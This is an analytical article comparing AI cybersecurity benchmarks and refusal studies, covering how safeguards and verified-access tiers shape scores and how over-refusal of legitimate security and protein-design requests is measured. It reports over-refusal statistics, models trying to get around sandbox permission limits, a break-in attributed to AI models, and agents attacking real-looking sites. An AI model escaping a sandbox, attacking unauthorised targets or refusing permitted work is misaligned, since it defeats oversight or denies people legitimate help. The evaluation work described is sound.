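A model can also produce zero PoCs by trying all 60 tasks and failing. Nemotron probably did, since it took longer per test than any other model on the leaderboard and used millions of tokens. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, had the two shortest times of all 48 models. GPT-6 Sol, which scored 77.98%, took about three times as long as Astra. Blocks at the start of each PoC task would explain the short times. A fault in the harness is less likely, because it would presumably have spoiled the patches too.

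OpenAI's own results are only partly consistent with this explanation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with default safeguards completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs). At that rate it would produce one or two PoCs in 60 tasks, and none about a quarter of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% in the same tests, which would be three in 60. On CyberBench, Sol must have produced at least 38, because it could not have scored 76.31% overall with fewer.

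OpenAI's completion rates therefore don't apply directly to CyberBench. Perhaps a file that merely crashes a program is mild enough to get past Sol's safeguards but not Astra's. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. Vals may also have had different access to different models.

Blocked requests are still the most likely reason for Astra's low score, but the total score alone can't prove it. The refusal count that Vals attaches to affected results could. A count near 60 would confirm the explanation, while a count near zero would mean that Astra attempted the tasks and failed, which would be hard to reconcile with its 100% on ExploitBench with safeguards off.

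For an ordinary customer who needs crashing files, GPT-6 Sol is the better choice whatever the cause. It produced at least 40 PoCs and cost $1.34 per test, compared with $1.84 for Astra. The two models may perform similarly on patches. GPT-6 Sol's score most likely consists of 40 PoCs and 50 patches, which is only four more patches than Astra produced.

### Why pairs are better evidence

With ordinary access, Opus 5.5 scores ten points below Opus 5, and Sonnet 5.5 scores two points below Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest line of models, scores higher than all four, at 75.48%. The models differ in training, size and safeguards, so these scores don't show which difference caused the gaps, or whether the newer models are worse at security.

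Testing one model under two levels of access removes most of these differences, because the tasks, harness and grader are the same and the model's underlying ability should be too. The table shows the three pairs that might allow such a comparison. Vals AI published the scores, tokens and costs, but the PoC and patch counts are inferred from the most likely split of each score.

| Row on the leaderboard | Score | PoCs (of 60) | Patches (of 56) | Tokens per test | Cost per test |
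|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | 15 | 48 | 4.77m | $2.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 74.58% | 37 | 49 | 6.80m | $4.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.91% | 25 | 46 | 5.99m | $1.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Cyber Range) | 70.30% | 34 | 47 | 11.36m | $4.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.31% | 38 | 50 | 4.34m | $3.05 |
| Daybreak Blue | 72.98% | 34 | 50 | 3.90m | $3.97 |

The Opus 5.5 pair is the clearest. With verified access, the model probably produced 22 more PoCs and one more patch. Other splits could give the same totals, such as 7 more PoCs and 15 more patches. But safeguards are more likely to block a request for a crashing file than one to repair a known bug, so most of the gain probably comes from the PoC track.

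About 36 of the 60 PoC tasks were blocked on the ordinary version, assuming the verified version was never blocked and the blocks fell evenly on easy and hard tasks. The ordinary version also used 30% fewer tokens per test, which is consistent with many of its tasks ending early. The cost per token is almost the same in both rows, which suggests Vals ran the model in much the same way each time.

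The 74.58% may still understate what Opus 5.5 can do. In ExploitGym, models with verified access kept their trained refusals, and some of the remaining failures on CyberBench could be refusals of that kind.

#### The other two pairs

Vals AI does not explain "Cyber Range" in its description of the benchmark. In security, a cyber range is an isolated network where people practise attack and defence, so the label may refer to an access arrangement for controlled testing or to a different test environment. The Cyber Range run used almost twice as many tokens as the ordinary Sonnet 5 run and cost about a third more per token. Longer uninterrupted tasks could explain some of this, but so could a change in settings. Until Vals defines the label, the 8.39-point gain can't be attributed to verified access.

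The "Daybreak Blue" row gives the name of OpenAI's access tier but not the model. The model could be GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers through that tier. If so, its score with verified access is 3.33 points lower than its ordinary score, a difference of four PoCs that chance could easily produce. Such a small difference would mean that Sol's ordinary safeguards blocked few of these tasks.

The row could instead be for Astra, since OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions to Daybreak Blue users. In that case, verified access would have raised the score by almost 32 points, from 41.07% to 72.98%. Depending on which model the row describes, verified access appears to have made either no difference or more difference than in any other pair.

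#### How much could be chance

A model can succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next, and CyberBench appears to record one result per task. If we treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool, each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the difference between two scores has a margin of ten or eleven points. Opus 5.5's gain of 19.22 points is well outside that margin, but Sonnet 5's gain is inside it, as is the gap between GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 with verified access.

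This calculation is cautious for a pair because both versions faced the same tasks. Results for individual tasks would give a better answer. Suppose Sonnet 5 produced nine more PoCs in the Cyber Range run. If it succeeded on nine tasks it had failed in the other run and lost none, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 250 comparisons. If it gained 24 tasks and lost 15, chance would produce a gap that large about once in five.

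Repeating each run on several days would help too, especially if the provider's safeguards are inconsistent. It would also reduce the risk that a temporary fault at the provider affects only one row.

### What verified access unlocks

The safeguards on Claude Opus 5, released in July, show how Anthropic's rules apply to CyberBench's tasks. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek, a trade news site. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs, penetration testing and requests for exploits. In its own apps, Anthropic sends these blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

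A CyberBench PoC task is close to the boundary between what Anthropic allows and what it blocks. The model reads source code, which is allowed, but it also gets the compiled program and has to make a file that triggers the flaw. A classifier could reasonably label this a search for bugs or the first step of an exploit. That may be why the ordinary Opus 5.5 seems to complete only some PoC tasks, although its safeguards may differ from those on Opus 5.

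These limits also affect people who don't work in security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as a model for everyday use and as the default on the company's Max subscription. A programmer who asks it to reproduce a crash could trigger the same classifiers.

Businesses and researchers accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can use a version of Opus 5 with looser restrictions. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers that the company also offers under the name Daybreak.

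| Programme or tier | Intended users | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Businesses and researchers | A less restricted version of Opus 5 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Most defenders doing authorised work | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Teams doing authorised vulnerability research and security testing | Specialised cyber models, which can also be used to confirm that an exploit works |

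These descriptions identify the intended users but don't include admission rules, the proof an applicant must provide, or how often the companies turn people down. A small firm can't tell from them whether it would get the access used for the 74.58% score.

Acceptance doesn't remove every restriction. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian-language article about AI refusing to help with cybersecurity, says that both companies still prohibit clearly harmful actions. OpenAI also requires a higher level of access for riskier work, such as controlled exploit development. Consistent with this, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of advanced cyber requests with Daybreak Blue in OpenAI's own test.

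Daybreak Red also changes the model. One model in this tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained further in specialised tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining several exploits into one attack. OpenAI also trained it to refuse fewer high-risk requests that have legitimate uses. Comparing Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber would show the combined effect of looser rules and greater skill, so it would be less useful than the Opus 5.5 pair for measuring the effect of access alone.

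### Verified users still meet refusals

Verified access may vary from day to day. InternetUA reported in July that people in the industry had complained that, even after verification, the same request could get a detailed answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another.

The article doesn't name the people who complained, say which programme they used or count the refusals. Language models' answers also vary at random, so some inconsistency would occur even if the safeguards never changed. But if verified users do get different treatment on different days, a single CyberBench run can't show how reliable their access is. A team deciding whether to pay for such a model could send the same authorised requests every day for a week and record the responses.

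Refusals at the PoC stage matter to defenders. In the article, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An attacker may have no way to reach the faulty code, or the flaw may appear only in a rare configuration. A controlled attack shows how urgent the repair is, and repeating it afterwards shows whether the patch works.

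Some teams run models on their own computers instead. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues use the leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering, or figuring out how a compiled program works. They search for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems, partly to avoid refusals and partly to avoid sending details of an unknown flaw to a cloud provider, since such a flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

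Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argued that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as the GLM family, which anyone can download and use without approval. The CyberBench results give this argument some support. GLM 5.3 scores 72.08%, about 17 points more than the ordinary Opus 5.5 and slightly less than the verified version. MiMo V2.6 Flash, another Chinese model, scores 75.36% and costs $0.05 per test, compared with $4.17 for the verified Opus 5.5.

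That doesn't make GLM a substitute for restricted models in all security work. GLM 5.1, an earlier version, triggered 13 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench and never gained control outside the sandbox. Crashing an open-source program is much easier than taking over a hardened browser, so a team that needs working exploits may find the gap between open and restricted models much larger than it is on CyberBench.

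The researchers in the article mostly don't want providers to abandon the restrictions, but they do want wider access for verified teams and clearer descriptions of what is allowed. They would also prefer providers to act against specific abuses rather than ban whole categories of technical requests.

### Whether a refusal should count as a failure

The case against Vals's rule is that it mixes a company's policy with its model's skill. Vals AI introduces CyberBench by asking whether AI agents can "find security bugs and patch them". If a provider blocks the PoC tasks, the score doesn't show whether its model can find the bugs. Astra ranks just above Nemotron, but Astra may have been stopped before it started, while Nemotron probably worked for most of an hour without success. OpenAI could raise Astra's score by tens of points by relaxing a filter, without improving the model.

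*Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure the requested model alone, from a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. CyberBench is practical. The argument for counting refusals is that customers buy a model and its restrictions together, so a security team that gets no crashing file can't reproduce the bug, whatever the reason. Scoring only the tasks a model answers would also reward it for refusing hard ones.

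This defence works for a ranking of products, but it treats refusals and failed attempts as equal. A refusal usually comes quickly and costs little, and the customer can send the task elsewhere. A failed attempt can take an hour, and the customer may deploy a patch that looks right but leaves the flaw open. Verified access may also remove a refusal, but it won't give the model a skill it lacks.

The equal weighting of the two tracks matters as much as the refusal rule, because few teams need both kinds of work equally. A team that runs its own fuzzer already has files that crash its software and mainly needs patches, so the leaderboard's separate Patch scores are more relevant to it. On those, Astra likely scored 46 of 56, close to GPT-6 Sol's 50. A team that has to confirm bug reports from outsiders needs the PoC scores from a row that matches its own access.

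## BB Arena and CatastropheBench: refusals reported apart from failures

On CyberBench, Vals AI counts refusals as failures, but two other testers record them separately. BB Arena drops models that refuse too often from its ranking, while the security company ZeroPath lists each model's refusals beside its score. Claude Opus 5 refused none of BB Arena's 100 tasks but refused in 10 of ZeroPath's 19 runs.

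### A hundred web targets with four steps each

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* is a leaderboard for version 2.0 of its benchmark, updated on 25 November 2026. Each model works as an agent against 100 web applications and APIs. BB Arena built these targets from its own security research and keeps them private so that models can't have trained on them. The model gets no source code or hints, much like an outside attacker.

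Each target has four steps, from the first break-in to the end of a chain of attacks, and a model solves the target only if it proves all four. For a step to count, the target's own checking software must have detected the action, and the model's log must contain the exact proof for that copy of the target. Every model uses the same harness and gets a first attempt and a retry.

BB Arena tested 31 configurations, each a single model at one effort level, and ranked 20 of them. The table shows the top six and two from lower down.

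| Model | Targets solved | Steps proven (of 400) | Refusals | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | 0 | 24.3 min |
| Grok 4.6 | 21 | 175 | 0 | 23.6 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | 0 | 24.7 min |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 152 | 0 | 16.6 min |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 132 | 0 | 24.6 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 | 1 | 10.3 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 | 88 | 0 | 5.9 min |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2.5 min |

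Opus 5's lead is too small to mean much. A score of 22 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the top four could easily change places by chance. DeepSeek solved the most targets on the first attempt, with 17, so at least five of Opus 5's 22 came on the retry. DeepSeek also completed the test for $33, compared with $923 for Opus 5.

### The eleven unranked configurations

BB Arena doesn't rank a configuration if safety refusals stopped it on more than 10 of the 100 targets. This rule removed 11 of the 31 configurations, which are listed on a separate refusals board.

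Without the rule, a reader could mistake a low score caused by refusals for a lack of skill, since a model that refuses 60 targets can show its skill on only 40. But the rule also limits the ranking to models that mostly comply. Any of the 11 excluded configurations could have solved more targets than Opus 5, even with refusals counted as failures. A model that refused 11 targets would need to solve only 23 of the other 89 to take the lead. Opus 5 could therefore rank anywhere from first to twelfth among all 31 configurations.

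The ranking includes no Fable or Mythos model, no Claude Opus 5.5, no GPT-6 Astra and nothing from Google. A model's absence doesn't show whether BB Arena excluded it or never tested it. BB Arena tested other recent models, such as Haiku 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so it probably didn't overlook all the missing ones. The 11 configurations may represent fewer than 11 models, since the same model at two effort levels counts twice.

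Other tests suggest that some of the missing models are very capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. With safeguards off, Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet BB Arena ranks Sol sixth and doesn't list Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than intended, but both models attacked the same network.

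Google's models may be another gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by A Security, an Israeli company, on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws per run, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came third with 86%, ahead of the xAI and OpenAI models. A Security gave its agents leads to follow, which makes the work easier than BB Arena's. GLM 5.3 came second in A Security's test but ranks twelfth in BB Arena, so a good result in one test doesn't guarantee one in the other.

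### Moving the threshold

Of the 20 ranked configurations, 19 had no refusals and Sol had one. Every unranked configuration had at least 11, so BB Arena could have set its limit anywhere from one to ten refusals and published the same ranking. A limit of zero would have removed only Sol, leaving GPT-6 Sol, which solved five targets, as OpenAI's best model.

Raising the limit above ten refusals would start to restore the missing models. The more targets a model refused, the more its refusals lowered its score. Suppose a model could solve 22 of the 100 targets but refuses 11 at random. It would lose about two solutions and finish with about 20, enough for fourth place. Leaving that model out loses far more information than counting its refusals as failures would. If it refused 90 targets, however, it would solve about two, and its score would be a very poor measure of its skill.

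BB Arena could avoid a cut-off by ranking all 31 configurations on their strict scores and showing the score each could have reached if it had solved every target it refused. A model with 20 solutions and 11 refusals would have a range of 20 to 31. Sol's range would be 12 to 13. Even that one refusal could affect the ranking, since Sol solved as many targets as Kimi and ranks below it only because it proved three fewer steps.

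The gap between one refusal and 11 might reflect the kind of access each configuration had. Anthropic's own tests show how much access can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and is not open to individual researchers. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids.

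Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which has ten challenges that each require a multi-stage cyber operation. The model had five attempts per challenge at each access level.

| Access | Trials blocked (of 50) | Trials completed | Result under a 10% refusal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | Unranked |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 | Unranked |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | Ranked, with 68% |

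ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, so Red Team Access had essentially no effect on its success rate. Under Defense Access, it completed all four trials that weren't blocked, for an answered-only score of 100% and a strict score of 8%. If BB Arena's rule applied to this test, Opus 5.5 would either be missing from the ranking or score 68%, depending on the access level of the tester's account.

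### Low scores without refusals

A model with no recorded refusals may still have made little effort. Fourteen of the 20 ranked configurations averaged 23 to 26 minutes per target, which suggests that many runs ended at a time limit. Haiku 5.5 averaged 2.5 minutes and solved nothing, although it had beaten Opus 5 by ten points on CyberBench.

Haiku may be good at working with source code but bad at probing a website from outside. It may also give up quickly, as Opus 4.7 did in ExploitGym. Haiku proved 18 steps without completing a target, so it made progress on at least six targets and wasn't blocked everywhere.

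GPT-6 Sol shows a similar pattern. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberBench but solved fewer than half as many targets here, in a little over half the time. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor Haiku has a recorded refusal. If their safety training makes them stop early without explicitly refusing, BB Arena's rule won't remove them, and their scores will look like a lack of skill.

### Two scores of zero on CatastropheBench

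ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) describes a much harder test. A model must find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write an exploit that runs code on the target machine from another computer. The benchmark uses current versions of seven programs: OpenSSH, Apache httpd, nginx, Apache Tomcat, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Firefox. It also includes six programs from 2010 and six from 2015, because ZeroPath expected older software to be easier to attack. Each model made 19 runs, which is consistent with one run per target.

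The model gets the target's source code but no internet access. Its exploit must run a small program on the target, and only that program can read a secret stored there. The grader tries the exploit on a fresh copy of the target and on a second copy built on another version of the operating system. An exploit earns half a point for working on the first copy and a full point for working on both. ZeroPath included two deliberately vulnerable systems to check that the test could register a success.

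| Model | Runs | Refusals | Exploits submitted | Exploits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Both models scored zero, but GPT-5.6 attempted all 19 targets and Opus 5 attempted only nine. Opus 5 submitted an exploit in three of its nine attempts (33%), a similar rate to GPT-5.6's seven of 19 (37%). This assumes that Opus 5 submitted nothing in the runs it refused.

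Opus 5's zero is weaker evidence of inability because it comes from fewer attempts. If we treat the targets as equally difficult, 19 failures make a true success rate above about 15% unlikely, while nine failures make only rates above about 28% unlikely. ZeroPath doesn't say which targets Opus 5 refused. Only seven of the programs are current, so at least three of the ten refusals involved old software, but Opus 5 could have attempted all seven current programs or none.

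This matters because ZeroPath wants CatastropheBench to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. In another post, ZeroPath argues that a benchmark with a target score of zero is the right way to anticipate events like the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But a refused run can't trigger a warning, even if the model could have carried out the attack, so a low score is reassuring only if the models tried.

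Without the refusals column, a reader would think that both models had failed 19 times. ZeroPath also found that some models had tried to get around the sandbox's permission limits, which the column doesn't show. Most of those attempts came from one family of models, which the company doesn't name.

### Why Opus 5 refused in one test and not the other

| | BB Arena | CatastropheBench |
|---|---|---|
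| Targets | Private web applications and APIs | Well-known servers, databases and a browser |
| Flaws | Known to the benchmark's makers | None known in the current versions |
| Source code | Not provided | Provided |
| Harness | The same for every model | Claude Code for Opus 5, Codex for GPT-5.6 |
| Opus 5's refusals | 0 of 100 targets | 10 of 19 runs |
| Opus 5's successes | 22 | 0 |

The difference in refusals between the two benchmarks is much too large to be chance. Anthropic's default blocks on Opus 5 cover both kinds of work, so we would expect refusals in both, and it is surprising that BB Arena had none.

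The most likely explanation for the difference is that BB Arena had verified access to Opus 5 and ZeroPath didn't, which alone could account for most of it. BB Arena's score chart has a label for "Verified cyber access", but its ranking table doesn't show which models had it, and ZeroPath doesn't state an access level for either model.

Verified access could also explain why GPT-5.6 didn't refuse on CatastropheBench, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed far more exploit work with Daybreak Blue in OpenAI's tests. ZeroPath may have had verified access from OpenAI but not from Anthropic, in which case the difference between ten refusals and none would come more from its accounts than from the models. However, Sol seemed to be blocked rarely on CyberBench even with ordinary access.

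The tasks may have contributed. A model or classifier could treat a request for a new exploit against OpenSSH, which runs on servers all over the internet, as more dangerous than a request to test an unfamiliar web application. The prompt's wording could strengthen or weaken this effect, but ZeroPath doesn't publish its prompt or define what it counts as a refusal.

The harness may also have affected the results, as it did in LatchBio's biology tests. If Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 whenever a classifier blocked a request, Opus 4.8 may have done some of the work in the nine runs that weren't refused, and the ten refusals may have come from Opus 5 itself. ZeroPath doesn't report any substitutions.

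Finally, the safeguards may have changed between the tests. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5 on 24 July, three days before the date on ZeroPath's post. (The post cites data from August, so ZeroPath must have edited it later.) BB Arena updated its results four months after that. A tester could measure how much access matters by running Opus 5 on ZeroPath's 19 targets with ordinary access and again with Red Team Access, using the same prompt and harness.

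### What the publishers sell

BB Arena sells hacking targets to AI developers for training their models, and advertises them at the top of its leaderboard. The best model solves only 22% of the benchmark's targets, which helps show developers why they might need such training. The benchmark could also favour BB Arena's customers, because a model trained on similar targets from the same maker might have an advantage even if the 100 benchmark targets stay private. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the targets are private.

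ZeroPath sells a product that finds and fixes software flaws, and advertises it below the CatastropheBench post. It benefits if companies worry about AI-driven attacks, although it reported that neither model succeeded. It has not released the benchmark publicly, but invites researchers who want to run it to get in touch.

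## Tests that measure the refusals themselves

ZeroPath's results show that Claude Opus 5 refused ten of its 19 runs, but not whether it was right to refuse. To judge a refusal, a tester has to decide beforehand which requests a model should refuse. Several research groups have built tests this way that score refusals instead of solved tasks.

### Two refusal rates and the gap between them

A single refusal rate is a poor way to rank models, because a model could rank as the safest by refusing every request or as the most useful by refusing none. Testers therefore sort their requests into harmful and legitimate ones and measure the refusal rate on each group.

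Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines the two rates:

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on legitimate requests

J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no legitimate one. It is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate, and negative for a model that refuses legitimate requests more often than harmful ones. Suppose four models each receive 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests.

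| Model | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 90 | 40 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Selective | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 0.75 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The selective model ranks third by overall refusal rate but first by J. Its overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. With 20 harmful requests and 180 legitimate ones, it would refuse 12.5% of them, but its J would still be 0.75.

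Two models can have the same J but differ in a way that matters to a buyer. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 25% of legitimate ones has a J of 0.70, and so does a model that refuses 72% and 2%. A company whose staff send only legitimate requests would have 25% of them refused by the first model and 2% by the second. A regulator worried about misuse might prefer the first model. Both need to see the two refusal rates as well as J.

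Early tests of this kind used everyday language. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* uses 450 prompts to pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. The lab now lists the test as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. More recent tests use specialist work in security and biology, where an expert may have to decide whether a request is harmful.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

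*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal on real security work. The researchers analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation is one request and one answer. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Every refusal counts as a mistake because the students had permission for everything they asked.

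The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate varied even more by task:

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak points) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the second group appears to be all the other requests in the set, not reworded copies of the first. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks in which students used those words, rather than from the words themselves.

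The vocabulary also explains only a small part of the refusals. The two rates average 12.2% only if about 5% of the requests contained the listed words, so roughly seven in eight refusals came from requests without any of them. Campbell and colleagues found much the same when they trained programs to predict refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a program that used the listed words and any claims of permission scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled an attack, regardless of the words it used.

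Students who said they were defenders or had permission were refused more often, 21.8% compared with 11.6%. The researchers suspect models treat such a claim as a possible trick, since anyone can make it. This is a good reason to check permission in advance, as verified access programmes do.

The 12.2% includes flat refusals as well as answers that referred the student to a professional or gave only general advice without usable details.

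The study has no harmful requests, so it can't give a J for any model, and a model that helped every attacker would get a perfect score. But a security manager can use it to see which jobs a model's refusals are likely to interrupt. Two models with the same capability score could be equally good at analysing malware when they try, but one might decline a third of the samples, which would hardly affect a team that mostly reads logs.

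### Agents on websites they should leave alone

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested for the opposite error, in which a model helps when it should refuse. They propose that an AI agent should never help to attack government, healthcare, power grid or transport systems, because it can't reliably check whether the user has permission and a mistake could do great harm. The agent should always help with obvious practice targets, and everything else depends on the context.

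Jones and colleagues ran eight models on 20 web security challenges, with five runs per model on each challenge. In the Medium mode, the agent sees a real organisation's website at its usual address, with a vulnerable page that the researchers have inserted through their own server. The agent should refuse in this mode. In one version of the Easy mode, the agent sees the real organisation's address but finds only a bare practice page. The researchers want the agent to notice this and help, so they count a refusal as over-refusal.

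| Model | Refused on practice pages (Easy) | Refused on realistic sites (Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Jones and colleagues emphasise the Medium results, where six of the eight models almost never refused, including three that never did. Five of the eight also refused at least 85% of the practice pages, so the Medium results alone are not enough to conclude that most agents are too willing to help. Subtracting the Easy refusal rate from the Medium rate gives a J of −0.38 for GPT-5.2 and −1, the lowest possible value, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate in both modes but was not good at telling the two kinds of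 target apart.

The negative values depend on a debatable label. An agent that sees a hospital's address and refuses to attack it is taking a sensible precaution, even if the page turns out to be a dummy. The instructions in the two modes may also have differed, which would affect the comparison. It is safer to conclude that refusals did not track whether the target was real than that the models preferred to attack real targets.

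The researchers also recorded whether an agent had examined the site before it refused. In only 18 of the 800 Medium runs did the agent do what they wanted, which was to look at the site, recognise what it was and refuse. Of GPT-5.2's 62 refusals, 13 were of this kind. In Hard mode, the agents only had to plan a security assessment of a real site, without attacking it. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time and most of the others never refused, though this was a milder request.

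An agent that breaks into whatever it finds gets full marks on a capability test. The score doesn't show whether the agent would stop if someone gave it the wrong address, which a company needs to know before letting it work unsupervised.

All the models in this study ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so Claude and Gemini may behave differently in their own tools. Most of the models are from late 2025, and the products tested in both cyber studies have since been superseded. By December 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had reached Claude Fable 5.2, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A buyer can reuse the methods but shouldn't expect the same percentages.

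### RefusalBench: one task, three levels of risk

In the competition data, risky vocabulary and risky tasks tended to come together. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, kept the task constant and varied only the biological risk. Their 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of protein-design work on three targets:

- a benign target, which is an ordinary human protein
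- a borderline target from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis
- a dual-use target, which is a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest controls

In May 2026, the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models. Three other language models classified the answers. The table shows seven of the 19 models, with J calculated in two ways.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | J, dual-use prompts | J, clearly harmful prompts |
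|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

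Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J. Kimi refuses the most and hardly distinguishes between a human protein and a controlled toxin. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% with Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A reader who saw only the overall refusal rate would think the newer model was safer.

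However, not every dual-use prompt deserves a refusal. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and scientists might use such a protein to neutralise the toxin. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no protective purpose. When they used those as the harmful requests, Gemini rose from eighth place to second. Gemini recognises plainly dangerous requests but helps with many in the grey area, so the right ranking depends on whether the reader wants a model to help with those.

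The two versions of J are easy to confuse because the paper uses the dual-use version as its main measure, while the project's website, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, defines J with the clearly harmful prompts. Gemini could therefore have a J of 0.13 in one place and 0.92 in the other, though Grok comes first in both.

J also doesn't distinguish partial help from full help, because the benchmark counts both as help rather than refusals. Gemini left important parts out of its answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Nine of the 18 leading models often did this. Some of their answers may be reasonable compromises, and others may give away the dangerous part with a warning attached. The researchers haven't yet analysed the content.

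#### The effect of the access path

Anthropic's four models together refused 43.8% of the benign prompts and 93.1% of the borderline ones, compared with 12.9% and 16.5% for the other providers' models. After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher through Anthropic's service. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78, because the estimate is based on only 18 models. They found no clear difference between American and Asian models, but with so few models they could easily have missed one.

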